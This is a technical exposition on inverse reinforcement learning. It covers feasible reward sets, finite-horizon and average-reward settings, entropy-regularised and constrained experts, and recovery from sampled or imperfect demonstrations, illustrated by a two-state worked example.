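Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, call this the "old" feasible set. They propose the one used here, which is the set of rewards under which the expert's policy has the maximum return from μ0. The new set contains the old one, and the two are equal if the expert visits every state. In the example with p = 0, the old set for aa covers 13.4% of rewards and the new one covers 41.9%.

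They made the change because a fixed set of demonstrations contains no actions from states the expert never enters, so an observer can't determine the old set from it, however many demonstrations there are. Metelli and colleagues avoid this problem in 2021 by assuming that the learner can ask the expert what it would do in any state. With that access, the old set is the better choice because it uses all of the answers. It is also safer if an agent trained on the reward may start somewhere else. The reward (1, 0, 0, 2) reproduces the behaviour of aa from state 1, but an agent that starts in state 2 would leave it.

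Computing the new set does not require knowing the expert's actions in unvisited states, but Lazzati and colleagues point out that it still requires the transition probabilities there. Both inequalities for the shared vertex (1, 0, 0, 0) involve rewards in state 2, because their coefficients come from the return a departing agent could get there. A dataset that doesn't cover those transitions therefore leaves the set uncertain. Even with such a dataset, the observer can always find one feasible reward, which assigns 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. The expert's return under this reward is 0, and no policy can exceed that, whatever the transition probabilities are.

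If the usual advantage test is applied only at the states the expert visits, it can accept a reward under which the expert's policy is not optimal. For the policy aa at p = 0, the restricted test is the single inequality 2r(1a) ≥ r(1b) + r(2a), and the reward (1, 0, 0, 4) passes it. Under this reward, however, bb has a return of 4/3 and aa only 1. The inequality compares staying in state 1 with moving to state 2 and staying there, as aa would, so it leaves out the reward of 4 for switching back.

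There are two ways to correct the test. One theorem in *Offline Inverse RL* still compares actions in visited states but requires the expert's action to be best under every completion. In the example, the completion that stays in state 2 gives the first inequality of the cone, and the completion that switches gives the second. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead compare actions by the return from taking each one once and then acting optimally, and require the expert's action to be among the best in every visited state.

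The second version is much easier to check. In a gridworld with 36 cells and four actions, a deterministic expert might visit only ten cells. Its policy then has 4²⁶ deterministic completions on the other 26 cells, and with 30 alternative actions in the visited cells, the first version has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ inequalities. The second requires only solving one planning problem and checking the expert's action in the ten visited cells.

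### Finite horizons

Suppose the process runs for H steps without discounting, and policies, rewards and transition probabilities may depend on the step h. The results above carry over if we treat each state-step pair as a separate state. Mifrani and Noll write out the flow constraints for this case. In each state, the frequencies must add up to μ0 at the first step and to the arrivals from the previous step at every later step.

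The function v now depends on the step as well. The feasible rewards under the every-state definition, which Metelli and colleagues take from *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), are

r_h(s,a) = v_h(s) − E[v_{h+1}(s′)|s,a] − u_h(s,a), with v_{H+1} = 0,

where u_h is non-negative and zero on the expert's actions. (The 2022 paper has a plus sign before the expected value of v_{h+1}. This is presumably a slip, since the terms would then no longer cancel.) For optimality from μ0, u_h only has to be zero on the pairs the expert visits at step h.

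Over a whole run, the shaping terms add up on average to v_1(s_1) − v_{H+1}(s_{H+1}), where s_{H+1} is the state after the last action. The first term depends only on the initial state, so it shifts every policy's expected return by the average of v_1 under μ0. The second term would depend on the final state, so v_{H+1} must be zero.

A nonzero potential that doesn't depend on the step violates this condition. With φ = (0, 1) in the two-state example and no discounting, the bonuses φ(s′) − φ(s) add up to φ(s_{H+1}) − φ(s_1), so the agent gets 1 more for finishing in state 2 than in state 1. Setting the potential to zero after the last step removes this incentive, because the last bonus is then −φ(s_H) for either action.

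Less shaping is possible if the observer requires the reward to be the same at every step. In the two-state example with H = 2, where the process can start in either state, all policies have equal returns only if the reward at the last step doesn't depend on the action. The reward must then be a function c(s) of the state alone. At the first step the agent chooses which state comes next, so c(1) must equal c(2). This leaves only constant rewards, whereas step-dependent rewards allow four dimensions of shaping.

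With a finite horizon, the two feasible sets coincide only if the expert visits every state at every step, including the first, which requires μ0 to be positive everywhere. This is stricter than in the discounted case, where the expert only had to visit each state at some point. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses a single initial state in most of its results, so there the two sets differ whenever there are at least two states and two actions. At the first step, the old set restricts the rewards in states where the process cannot be, while the new set leaves them free.

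### Terminal states

Many tasks end when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as a goal. In the discounted setting, we can represent this by an absorbing state T, which the process never leaves. A shaping reward then equals v(T) − γv(T) = (1−γ)v(T) at every step after the agent arrives. But the agent receives no reward after the task ends, so the potential v must be zero at every terminal state.

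Shaping can change the best policy when the process terminates. Suppose the two-state process ends as soon as it reaches state 2. Staying in state 1 gives a reward of 0.4 per step, for a discounted total of 0.8 at γ = 1/2, and leaving gives 0, so the best policy is to stay. Now add shaping with φ = (0, 2). The bonus is 0 for staying and 1/2 · 2 = 1 for leaving, so the agent leaves, since 1 is more than 0.8. If the process continued in state 2 instead, shaping would add a reward of −1 at every later step. Discounted to the moment of leaving, these rewards sum to −1/2 − 1/4 − … = −1, which cancels the bonus.

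### Long-run averages

In some problems the return is the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. We assume that the process is unichain, which means that under every deterministic policy there is a single set of states in which the process eventually stays and keeps returning to each of them. The long-run frequencies then do not depend on the start. They satisfy

Σ_a d(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′) and Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) = 1,

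so μ0 drops out of the polytope. The second equation is now necessary because the first set of equations also holds for d = 0.

The feasible rewards have the form

r(s,a) = c + v(s) − E[v(s′)|s,a] − u(s,a),

where c is the optimal average reward and u is zero on the pairs with positive long-run frequency. Adding v(s) − E[v(s′)|s,a] to a reward leaves every average unchanged, and adding a constant c raises all of them by c. If every state has positive long-run frequency under some policy, the lineality space again has n dimensions. The constant contributes one, and v contributes n−1 because adding the same number to every v(s) has no effect.

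States that the expert passes through only for a limited time now count as unvisited, so policies can share a vertex for every μ0. The two-state process is not unichain, because aa stays in whichever state it starts in. Suppose, though, that action a in state 1 fails 10% of the time and leads to state 2. The process is then unichain, and both aa and ba end up in state 2 for good, with the long-run frequencies (0, 0, 1, 0). The cone at this vertex is

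11r(2a) ≥ 10r(1a) + r(2b) and 2r(2a) ≥ r(1b) + r(2b),

from the comparisons with ab and bb. The discounted cone of ba contains an inequality for each of its two choices. Here both inequalities concern leaving state 2, and the observer learns nothing about whether the expert prefers to leave state 1 quickly or slowly.

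## What changes if the expert is entropy-regularised or constrained?

An expert who only maximises return can always choose a deterministic policy, but real demonstrators vary their actions. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods model this by adding a bonus for acting randomly to the expert's objective. The bonus shifts the set of feasible rewards and can shrink it. Other experts must respect limits, such as a cap on time spent in a dangerous area, and a limit that binds enlarges the set.

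### The shifted cone

Suppose the expert maximises r·d − f(d) over F, the set of occupancy measures in D that satisfy the safety constraints ψ_i·d ≤ b_i. The regulariser f is convex and continuous. Each ψ_i assigns a cost to every state-action pair, and b_i caps the discounted average of that cost. A constraint is active at d_E if it holds with equality there.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the expert is optimal from μ0 under r exactly when

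r ∈ ∂f(d_E) + N_F(d_E).

Here N_F(d_E) is the normal cone of F, and ∂f(d_E) is the subdifferential of f, the set of all vectors g with f(d) ≥ f(d_E) + g·(d − d_E) for every d where f is defined. Each g is the slope of a plane that touches the graph of f at d_E and never rises above it. If f is differentiable at d_E, the only such g is the gradient. Written out, the feasible rewards are

r = g + Mᵀv − u + Σ_i ξ_i ψ_i,

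where v and u are as in the slack form, and the multipliers ξ_i ≥ 0 are zero for inactive constraints. With f = 0 and no constraints, only the slack form remains.

One half of the proof needs only the definitions. If r = g + h with h in the normal cone, then for every d in F

r·d − f(d) ≤ r·d_E − f(d_E) + h·(d − d_E) ≤ r·d_E − f(d_E),

so the expert is optimal. For the other half, suppose that f is differentiable and that h = r − ∇f(d_E) is not in the normal cone. Then some d in F has h·(d − d_E) > 0. Since h is the gradient of the expert's objective, a small step from d_E towards d improves the objective. The step stays in F because F is convex, so the expert was not optimal. If f has kinks, a theorem of Moreau and Rockafellar replaces this argument.

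If f is strictly convex, every reward has exactly one optimal occupancy measure. The feasible sets of two different experts therefore can't overlap, and optimising any feasible reward reproduces the expert's behaviour. The zero reward is now feasible for only one expert, instead of all of them.

Regularisers usually act on the policy, so that f(d) = Σ_s x(s)Ω(π(·|s)) for a convex function Ω of the action probabilities, where x(s) is the total frequency of state s. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that f inherits convexity from Ω. (They claim the same for strict convexity on all non-negative vectors, which is too strong, because f is linear on the segment from d to 2d. Within D the claim holds, and that is enough for a unique optimum.)

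### Why entropy leaves only shaping

The most common choice is Shannon entropy, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero for a deterministic choice and largest for a uniform one. The expert collects β times the entropy of its action probabilities at every step, where β > 0 is the temperature. The regulariser and its gradient are

f(d) = β Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) log(d(s,a)/x(s)) and ∇f(d)(s,a) = β log π(a|s).

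The gradient goes to minus infinity as π(a|s) approaches zero. Suppose the expert never takes some action and considers taking it with a small probability ε. The loss in reward is at most proportional to ε, while the gain in entropy is about −βε log ε, which is larger once ε is small enough. An optimal expert therefore takes every action with positive probability in every state it visits. If every state is reachable, d_E has no zero entries and lies in the relative interior of D. The slack u disappears, and without safety constraints the feasible rewards are

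r = β log π_E + Mᵀv.

The feasible reward set of an entropy-regularised expert is a single translate of the shaping subspace U. In the 36-cell gridworld, this set has 36 dimensions, whereas the normal cone of an unregularised deterministic expert has 144.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reached the result through a Bellman equation. The optimal regularised policy satisfies

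π(a|s) = exp((r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)|s,a] − v(s))/β),

where v is the optimal regularised value function. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the formula above. So the observer can pick any v, and there is exactly one reward for which v is the value function and the observed policy is optimal. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the temperature and the exact policy.

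In the two-state example, let the true reward be (0, 0, 1, 0) and β = 1. The expert no longer follows ba strictly. It leaves state 1 with probability 0.586 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.794. The feasible rewards are

(−0.88, −0.53, −0.23, −1.58) + Mᵀv,

and v = (1.76, 2.46) gives back (0, 0, 1, 0). The reward (0, 0, 2, 0) is no longer feasible, although it ranks all policies in the same order, because an expert with that reward would stay in state 2 more often. Knowing the temperature fixes the scale.

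The result depends on coverage, because rewards at a state that no policy reaches from μ0 remain free, as they were without entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour express this requirement as Slater's condition. As written, the condition excludes nothing, since every non-empty convex set in finite dimensions has a point in its relative interior. Their proof for entropy uses the stronger condition that some permitted occupancy measure is positive at every state-action pair.

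With infinitely many states or actions, some rewards remain undetermined even at reachable states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) treats finite-horizon processes on Borel spaces, which include continuous states and actions. In this setting, the expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping and changes on events that have probability zero under that policy. For example, an expert who chooses a steering angle from a continuous range picks any particular angle with probability zero, so the reward for that angle can take any value. Changing the reward over an interval of angles would alter the policy.

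The observer needs outside information to select one reward from the translate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state and proves that exactly one feasible reward meets this condition. A common special case in economics is an action with a known reward, such as doing nothing. If the observer in the example knows that 1a and 2b both have reward 0, the only feasible reward is (0, 0, 1, 0). If the observer wrongly assumes that 1a and 2a have reward 0, they get (0, 1, 0, −2), which explains the behaviour equally well.

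### Regularisers that allow zero probabilities

Entropy shrinks the set because its gradient is unbounded at the boundary of D. Other regularisers have bounded gradients there, including the squared norm ‖d‖²/2 and the sparse Tsallis entropy, which is designed to give some actions probability zero.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example that shows the difference, a process with one state, two actions and the reward (0, 2). Shaping in a single state only adds the same constant to both rewards, so the observer can learn at most the gap r(2) − r(1) = 2.

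With entropy regularisation and β = 1, the expert's action probabilities are proportional to 1 and e², so its policy is approximately (0.12, 0.88). The log-probabilities differ by exactly 2, so the observer recovers the reward up to an additive constant.

With the squared norm, the expert always takes action 2. The regulariser's gradient at (0, 1) is also (0, 1), and action 1 has frequency zero, so the feasible rewards are (0, 1) plus any constant, minus any non-negative amount at action 1. The observer learns only that the gap g is at least 1. If g had been between −1 and 1, the expert would have taken action 2 with probability (1+g)/2, and the observer could have recovered g exactly. So with this regulariser, how much the observer can learn depends on the reward.

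### Active safety constraints

In the same process, now suppose that an entropy-regularised expert can take action 2 at most three quarters of the time. Without the limit it would do so 88% of the time, so the constraint is active and the policy is (1/4, 3/4). An observer who doesn't know about the limit computes a gap of log(3/4) − log(1/4) = log 3 ≈ 1.10, which excludes the true reward. An observer who does know adds the ray of the active constraint, which raises the reward of action 2 by any non-negative amount. The inferred gap is then at least 1.10, which includes the true gap of 2. Entropy regularisation therefore no longer identifies the reward up to shaping when a safety constraint is active.

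The table collects what an observer who knows the expert's objective learns when the true reward is (0, 2).

| Expert's objective | Policy | Inferred gap r(2) − r(1) |
|---|---|---|
| return only | (0, 1) | at least 0 |
| return with squared norm | (0, 1) | at least 1 |
| return with entropy | (0.12, 0.88) | exactly 2 |
| return with entropy, action 2 at most 3/4 | (1/4, 3/4) | at least 1.10 |

Constraints have the same effect without a regulariser. In the two-state example, ba stops being optimal under the reward (0, x, 1, 0) once x exceeds 3, because repeating the switch from state 1 then earns a higher return. Suppose a safety constraint caps d(1b) at 1/4, its value under ba. Repeating the switch would break the limit, so ba is optimal for every x ≥ −1. The constraint cuts off the corner bb of the kite and adds the ray (0, 1, 0, 0) to the cone at ba.

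For a strictly convex regulariser, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the constrained expert behaves exactly like an unconstrained one with the reward r − Σ_i ξ_i ψ_i, for suitable multipliers ξ_i. In the one-state example with entropy, the multiplier is 0.90 and the modified reward is (0, 1.10). An observer who ignores the constraint can therefore infer a reward that reproduces the behaviour, but this reward combines the expert's preferences with the effect of the constraint, so it can mispredict what the expert would do if the constraint were lifted.

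The equivalence also requires a reward class that can express the penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in the gridworld with an entropy-regularised expert whose visit frequency was capped at 2% in each of two regions. When the inference included these constraints, the recovered rewards reproduced the expert's occupancy measure with a total absolute error below 0.000002. Without them, the error was 0.095 for rewards that could vary only in the 20 boundary cells, and 0.0093 for rewards that could vary in all 36 cells.

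The equivalence fails without a regulariser. If the one-state expert has the reward (0, 1), the same limit of 3/4 and no entropy bonus, it again chooses (1/4, 3/4). The modified reward is then (0, 0), which makes every policy optimal, including those that break the limit. An observer who ignores the constraint sees the expert use both actions and concludes that it is indifferent between them.

### Does entropy resolve the ambiguity?

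The smaller feasible set comes from an assumption about why the expert randomises. If an expert uses every action in every state, the feasible set is U when the observer assumes that the expert maximises return alone, and β log π_E + U when the observer assumes entropy regularisation. Both sets have n dimensions, but they have no reward in common unless the policy is uniform. For a deterministic expert such as ba, no reward is feasible under the entropy model.

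The model can also fit any policy that gives every action positive probability. With v = 0, the formula gives the feasible reward β log π_E, which only restates the action probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that this reward fits any such policy, whatever process produced it, and need not be the agent's own. If the model is correct, the same reward is enough to compare policies in the original environment. In the two-state example, log π_E puts ba ahead of aa by 0.25 and ahead of ab and bb by 0.75, as the true reward does. An observer who only wants this ranking can therefore estimate the policy and take logarithms.

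Assuming the wrong temperature doesn't change how the inferred reward ranks policies. For example, an observer who assumes 2β instead of β infers 2r plus shaping, and doubling a reward preserves the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong temperature is the only mistake about an entropy-regularised expert's behaviour that always preserves the ranking. The scale of the reward still matters for training, because an agent trained on 2r with the correct temperature will act less randomly than the expert.

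Errors about the kind of randomness are more serious. Suppose that the expert in the two-state example has the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) and no entropy bonus. It intends to follow ba but slips and takes the other action 10% of the time. An observer who assumes entropy with β = 1 infers the reward

(−2.30, −0.11, −0.11, −2.30)

plus shaping. Under this reward ba is still the best policy, but aa and bb tie, although aa is better than bb under the true reward.

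If the expert slips 45% of the time in state 2 and still 10% of the time in state 1, the inferred reward is (−2.30, −0.11, −0.60, −0.80) plus shaping, and even the policy it makes optimal is wrong. That policy is bb, with an inferred return of −0.45 against −0.47 for ba, but its true return is 0, the lowest possible. An entropy-regularised expert would receive a large bonus for near-random choices in state 2. The observer therefore attributes part of the expert's tendency to stay there to that bonus, and infers too low a reward for staying.

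Modelling the expert as Boltzmann-rational instead avoids this error. Such an expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(q(s,a)/β), where q(s,a) is the return from taking a in s and then acting optimally, with no entropy bonus. Skalse and Abate show that this model also identifies the reward up to shaping, once the observer averages over next states. An observer who uses it infers the correct optimal policies whenever the expert's most likely actions are the optimal ones and every action has positive probability. In the example, the observer would find that ba is optimal despite the slips. But here too, the observer is guaranteed to recover the full ranking only if the expert is Boltzmann-rational at some temperature. The observer can't tell from the policy alone which of the two models to use, because each can explain any policy that gives every action positive probability.

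Small departures from the assumed behaviour can also matter. In a one-state process with entropy regularisation, β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.02, the expert takes the better action 50.5% of the time. A drop of one percentage point, to 49.5%, reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward can rule out such reversals, however small the departure. Their proof relies on rewards close to zero, under which the expert acts almost at random, and they consider such rewards unlikely in practice. At a gap of 2, the same drop, from 88.1% to 87.1%, would lower the inferred gap only to 1.91.

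## What remains of the set when the expert's occupancy is estimated or suboptimal?

The preceding results assume that the observer knows d_E exactly. In practice the observer has a limited number of recorded trajectories, often from a demonstrator who makes mistakes. The normal cone is sensitive to both problems, because its dimension depends on which entries of d_E are zero, and an arbitrarily small error can change which ones are zero.

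### A mistake that costs almost nothing

In the two-state example, suppose the demonstrator mixes ba with weight 0.96 and aa with weight 0.04. The occupancy measure is

d = (0.02, 0.24, 0.74, 0).

In state 1, this demonstrator stays once in thirteen visits (0.02/0.26). Under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), these mistakes lower its return by only 0.01, from the best possible 0.75 to 0.74. But d lies on the side of the kite between ba and aa, where every reward in the exact cone satisfies 2r(1a) = r(1b) + r(2a), which this reward violates. An observer who assumes exact optimality and has the other three entries right must conclude that staying in state 1 earns 1/2 per step. If the demonstrator also makes occasional mistakes in state 2, d moves inside the kite and the cone shrinks to the shaping subspace U, under which all policies have the same return.

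Small errors within D can only remove rewards from the feasible set. Every point of D close enough to d_E has positive frequency wherever d_E does, so by the slack form its normal cone lies inside N(d_E). Every reward the observer finds therefore makes the true expert optimal, but the observer misses almost all the other rewards that do, usually including the true one.

Sampling alone can't add an action that a deterministic expert never takes, as long as the record is accurate, but it can put the estimated occupancy outside D. Suppose an observer records 100 long trajectories of ba, and 53 of them start in state 1. The empirical frequencies are (0, 0.265, 0.735, 0). State 1 has departures of 0.265 but arrivals of only 0.25, so this vector lies outside D and has no normal cone. Applying the inequality r·d ≥ r·d′ to it anyway gives wrong results. The shaping reward (1, 2, 0, −1) passes and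 its negative fails, although neither affects the ranking of policies. The true reward also fails, because 0.735 is less than 0.75.

If the observer knows P and μ0, they can estimate the action probabilities from the data and compute the occupancy measure of the resulting policy. In this example, that recovers ba exactly. It doesn't help with the demonstrator who really does slip, and for an expert who randomises it can cause the opposite error. If the data miss an action that the expert sometimes takes, the observer's cone has too many dimensions. For an action the expert takes 1% of the time, the observer needs about 300 visits to its state for a 95% chance of seeing it.

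### Allowing a small loss

The usual remedy is to ask only for near-optimality. Write gap(r, d) for the highest return under r minus the return of d. The relaxed set contains the rewards with gap(r, d) ≤ ε. In linear-programming form, it contains r if some v satisfies

Mᵀv ≥ r and (1−γ)μ0·v − r·d ≤ ε.

With slack u = Mᵀv − r, the second condition becomes u·d ≤ ε. The exact cone requires zero slack on every pair the demonstrator visits, while the relaxed set only requires that the total slack, weighted by occupancy, be at most ε. Under (0, 0, 1, 0) the slack at 1a is 1/2, so the demonstrator above has u·d = 0.02 · 1/2 = 0.01.

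The tolerance ε makes the set stable under errors in the expert's estimated frequencies. If two frequency vectors differ by at most η in total absolute value and the entries of r lie between 0 and 1, their returns under r differ by at most η. Raising ε by η therefore keeps every reward that was in the set for the true frequencies.

However, the short list of advantage inequalities no longer suffices. Suppose a reward gives the pairs 1a and 2b a slack of −2ε each, relative to the value function of ba. Then aa and bb each outperform ba by ε, which is allowed, but ab makes both changes and outperforms it by 2ε. The comparison with ab, which was redundant in the exact cone, is now necessary, so the observer needs the linear program with v.

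The relaxed set isn't a cone either, because scaling a reward scales its gap by the same factor. Even a reward that fits the demonstrator badly enters the set if it is made small enough. The reward (0, 0, −1, 0) penalises what the demonstrator does most and has a gap of 0.74, but a hundredth of it has a gap of 0.0074 and is in the set at ε = 0.01. So ε is only meaningful once the observer fixes the scale of r, for instance by restricting r to the simplex, where the entries are non-negative and sum to 1.

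The simplex fixes the scale only partly, since it contains the uniform reward, for which every gap is zero. Mix 99% of the uniform reward with 1% of (1, 0, 0, 0) to get

(0.2575, 0.2475, 0.2475, 0.2475).

The best policy under this reward is ab, the opposite of what the expert does in both states, but the demonstrator's gap is only 0.0073. The same dilution works for any reward, so for any ε > 0 the relaxed set doesn't rule out any ranking of policies. It only limits how much return can be at stake in a ranking.

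### Offline data

The 2024 linear-programming framework of Kim and colleagues is for an observer who has N independent H-step trajectories, knows neither d_E nor P, and can't collect more data. Substituting the empirical transition frequencies into the flow-conservation constraints can make even the expert infeasible, for the same reason as the 53 starts above. Kim and colleagues therefore replace the equations with inequalities that have a chosen tolerance, and also allow a duality gap of up to ε_g. The estimated set is still a polyhedron, so a linear program can search it.

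Their guarantee compares the expert with policies that use each pair at most B times as often as the expert does. With probability at least 1−3δ, a reward from the estimated set makes the expert optimal among these policies to within

ε_g + (1+B)γ^H + (1−γ^H)√((2/N) log(1/δ)) + B(1−γ^H)√((2|S||A|/N) log(2/δ)).

The second term is the error from cutting trajectories short, and it falls exponentially with H. The last two terms shrink as 1/√N, so halving them takes four times as many trajectories. For a gridworld with 144 state-action pairs, rewards between −1 and 1, B = 10 and δ = 0.05, reducing the last term to 0.1 takes about 10.6 million trajectories. This is a worst-case figure, and a typical problem may need far fewer.

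The restriction to policies close to the expert's matters more than the rate. If the expert is deterministic and visits every state, any other policy uses some state-action pair that the expert never uses, so the guarantee covers only the expert's own policy. Kim and colleagues state that a large enough B covers all policies, but they set the ratio of frequencies to zero wherever the expert's frequency is zero, so the flow equations in ratio form omit whatever a policy does at those pairs. For ba, even with unlimited data, their constraints allow the reward (0, −1, −1, 0), under which ba has the lowest return of the four deterministic policies. Maximising the expert's lead over a random policy, as they suggest, would avoid this particular reward.

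A larger tolerance ε_g allows rewards under which the expert does worse. When ε_g is zero, the set is never empty, because it always contains the zero reward, but it can contain little besides such degenerate rewards.

### How many samples does the whole set need?

Measuring the accuracy of an estimated set requires a distance between sets. The one-sided Hausdorff distance from the estimated set to the true set is the largest distance from any reward in the estimated set to its nearest truly feasible reward. It measures the error from spurious rewards, while the distance from the true set to the estimated set measures the error from missing ones.

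Some plausible criteria are too weak. In their 2024 work on continuous spaces, Kamoutsi and colleagues examine a criterion from earlier papers on finite processes. It requires that, for every recovered reward, there is some feasible reward under which the policy trained on the recovered one does almost as well as the expert. As they write it, any estimate meets this criterion, because the zero reward is feasible and all policies do equally well under it. (Their proof uses a pure shaping reward instead.) The criterion can reject an estimate only if a normalisation excludes such rewards.

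Lazzati and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Metelli and co-authors with the first sample-complexity analysis of the feasible set. That paper assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair the learner queries. In 2022, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* dropped the simulator and had the learner explore by running trajectories. In 2023, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli returned to the generative model and gave an algorithm whose sample complexity matches a lower bound, so no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

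The slack form shows why estimating the whole set takes many samples. For fixed v and u, the reward Mᵀv − u under the true transition probabilities differs from the one under estimated probabilities, at each state-action pair, by γ times the error in the expected value of v at the next state. For a single v, averaging over K sampled next states gives an error of order 1/√K. But the feasible set contains rewards for every v, so the observer must estimate the entire distribution over next states well enough for all of them at once. If an action can lead to any of n states, the error in that distribution is of order √(n/K), so the observer needs about n times as many samples per pair as for a single v.

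*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) matches rewards in this way. It treats the feasible set as the image of a map that takes a value function and a set of advantages to a reward. Its offline method penalises state-action pairs that rarely appear in the data. Kim and colleagues object that the penalties make the estimated set non-convex, which complicates the search for a particular reward in it. They also note that the error bounds in this line of work grow with 1/π_min, where π_min is the expert's smallest positive action probability. This is the rare-action problem again, since seeing a rare action once turns an inequality into an equation.

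When the data don't cover part of the environment, more trajectories of the same kind don't help. For this case, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli proposed in *Offline Inverse RL* to estimate a subset and a superset of the feasible set, and showed that these are the tightest an observer can learn.

### Continuous states and actions

For continuous spaces, Kamoutsi and colleagues relax both conditions of the linear program. Stated for rewards instead of costs, the relaxed conditions require some v whose slack is at least −ε everywhere and has a discounted sum of at most ε along the expert's path. They prove that such a v exists exactly when the expert is within ε(2−γ)/(1−γ) of the best total discounted reward. At γ = 0.99 the factor multiplying ε is 101, mostly because rewards are summed over time instead of averaged. The exact feasible set is the intersection of the relaxed sets over all ε > 0.

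They normalise by requiring the slack to integrate to 1 over all states and actions, instead of using the simplex. This excludes constant rewards, whose slack is zero.

With continuous state and action spaces, the problem has infinitely many unknowns and constraints. To make it finite, one can write the cost and value function as combinations of finitely many basis functions and enforce the slack condition only at randomly drawn state-action pairs. With enough draws, the recovered cost is nearly feasible with high probability, up to an error that depends on how well the basis functions fit. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the combined dimension of the state and action spaces, but the number of expert trajectories grows only in proportion to 1/((1−γ)²ε²), so the bottleneck is computation and simulator calls rather than demonstrations.

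The test of the method used a one-dimensional linear system with a quadratic cost, nine basis functions for the cost and three for the value function. Over 1,000 runs, the success rate rose with the number of draws, as the theory predicts, and the method needed far fewer draws than the bound.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Even with perfect estimates, there may be no optimal expert to observe. In 2026 Kim and colleagues studied K demonstrators with occupancy measures d₁, …, d_K and declared levels ε₁, …, ε_K, where each ε_k is an upper bound on the gap of demonstrator k under the true reward. The joint set is the intersection of the K relaxed sets within the simplex. It contains r if some v satisfies

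Mᵀv ≥ r and (1−γ)μ0·v − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every k.

The same v applies to all the demonstrators, because the optimal value function for r does not depend on who is acting. Each additional demonstrator adds one inequality.

An extra inequality can't enlarge the set, but it may be redundant. A new demonstrator with occupancy measure d′ and level ε′ removes at least one reward exactly when ε′ is smaller than the largest gap(r, d′) over the current set. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Let Z be the set of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the total frequency that the new one puts outside Z. The set shrinks strictly if

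ε′ < α/|Z|.

The reward that equals 1/|Z| on every pair in Z and zero on every other pair shows this. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so it is in the current set, but the new demonstrator falls short of the optimum by α/|Z|.

The condition is hard to meet. If Z contains only 1b and 2a, the pairs that ba uses, the threshold is 1/4 for aa and 1/2 for ab. Under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), these policies have gaps of 1/4 and 3/4, so no honest level satisfies either threshold.

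### Two recovery bounds

Let d* be the occupancy measure of the unseen optimal policy. Kim and colleagues measure recovery by G, the largest gap(r, d*) over all rewards r in the joint set. If G is zero, every reward in the joint set makes d* optimal. In general, the one-sided Hausdorff distance from the joint set to the feasible set of d* is at most G times a constant that depends on the environment.

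Both bounds assume that the declared levels don't exclude any of the rewards the observer wants to recover. The first is

G ≤ min { ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε },

where (d, ε) ranges over all weighted averages of the pairs (d_k, ε_k). For a fixed reward, the gap of an average is the average of the gaps, so d has a gap of at most ε, and moving from d to d* changes the return by at most ‖d − d*‖₁. For the single demonstrator at (0.02, 0.24, 0.74, 0) with level 0.01, the bound is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The actual value of G is 0.01/0.96, or about 0.0104.

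Averaging helps less than one might expect from the formula. If the optimal policy is deterministic, d* is a vertex. An average of points in D is close to a vertex only if most of its weight is on points near that vertex, so in this case the first bound is small only when some demonstrator is nearly optimal.

The second bound doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator. It starts from the identity

gap(r, d_k) = gap(r, d*) + r·(d* − d_k).

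A bad reward r, with gap(r, d*) > δ, is excluded if the second term, the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator under r, is at least ε_k − δ for some demonstrator, because the sum then exceeds ε_k. The theorem guarantees this when some reference reward r′ makes d* optimal, the demonstrator's gap under r′ is between ε_k − δ and ε_k, and the optimal policy's lead is larger under r than under r′. If every bad reward has such a demonstrator and reference reward, then G ≤ δ. A compactness argument shows that finitely many demonstrators are enough if the condition also holds for rewards with gap(r, d*) = δ > 0.

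Kim and colleagues describe this as a coverage condition, but visiting every pair isn't enough. In the two-state example, the demonstrators could be aa and bb, with true reward (0, 0, 1, 0) and exact levels 1/4 and 3/4. Each chooses correctly in one state, and together they visit all four pairs. Yet the reward (1, 0, 0, 0) gives them the same gaps, 1/4 and 3/4, so it stays in the joint set, and ba has a return of zero under it. The data look the same if states 1 and 2 swap names, so we can't tell from them which state is the good one.

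Dilution also sets a lower bound on G. Let S be the largest gap that d* has under any reward in the simplex, and let ε_min be the smallest declared level. If a reward that attains S is mixed into the uniform reward with weight ε_min, no demonstrator's gap exceeds ε_min, so the mixture is in the joint set and G is at least S·ε_min. For ba, S is 3/4, so if every level is 0.1, G can't fall below 0.075 however many demonstrators the observer adds. Exact recovery requires at least one demonstrator with level zero, who must be optimal under the true reward.

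### Comparison with fitting one reward

Common methods for mixed demonstrations fit a single reward to all the data. A maximum-entropy estimator treats each demonstrator as entropy-regularised, assumes that worse demonstrators act more randomly, and chooses the reward that maximises the likelihood of their demonstrations. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which the first bound is arbitrarily small, but this estimator still picks a reward whose optimal policy is far from optimal under the true reward. For example, suppose a process has one state and two actions, one demonstrator is nearly optimal, and many others always choose the worse action. With enough bad demonstrators, the estimated reward is higher for the worse action. In the joint set, the bad demonstrators have level 1, so their inequalities exclude no rewards, however many of these demonstrators there are.

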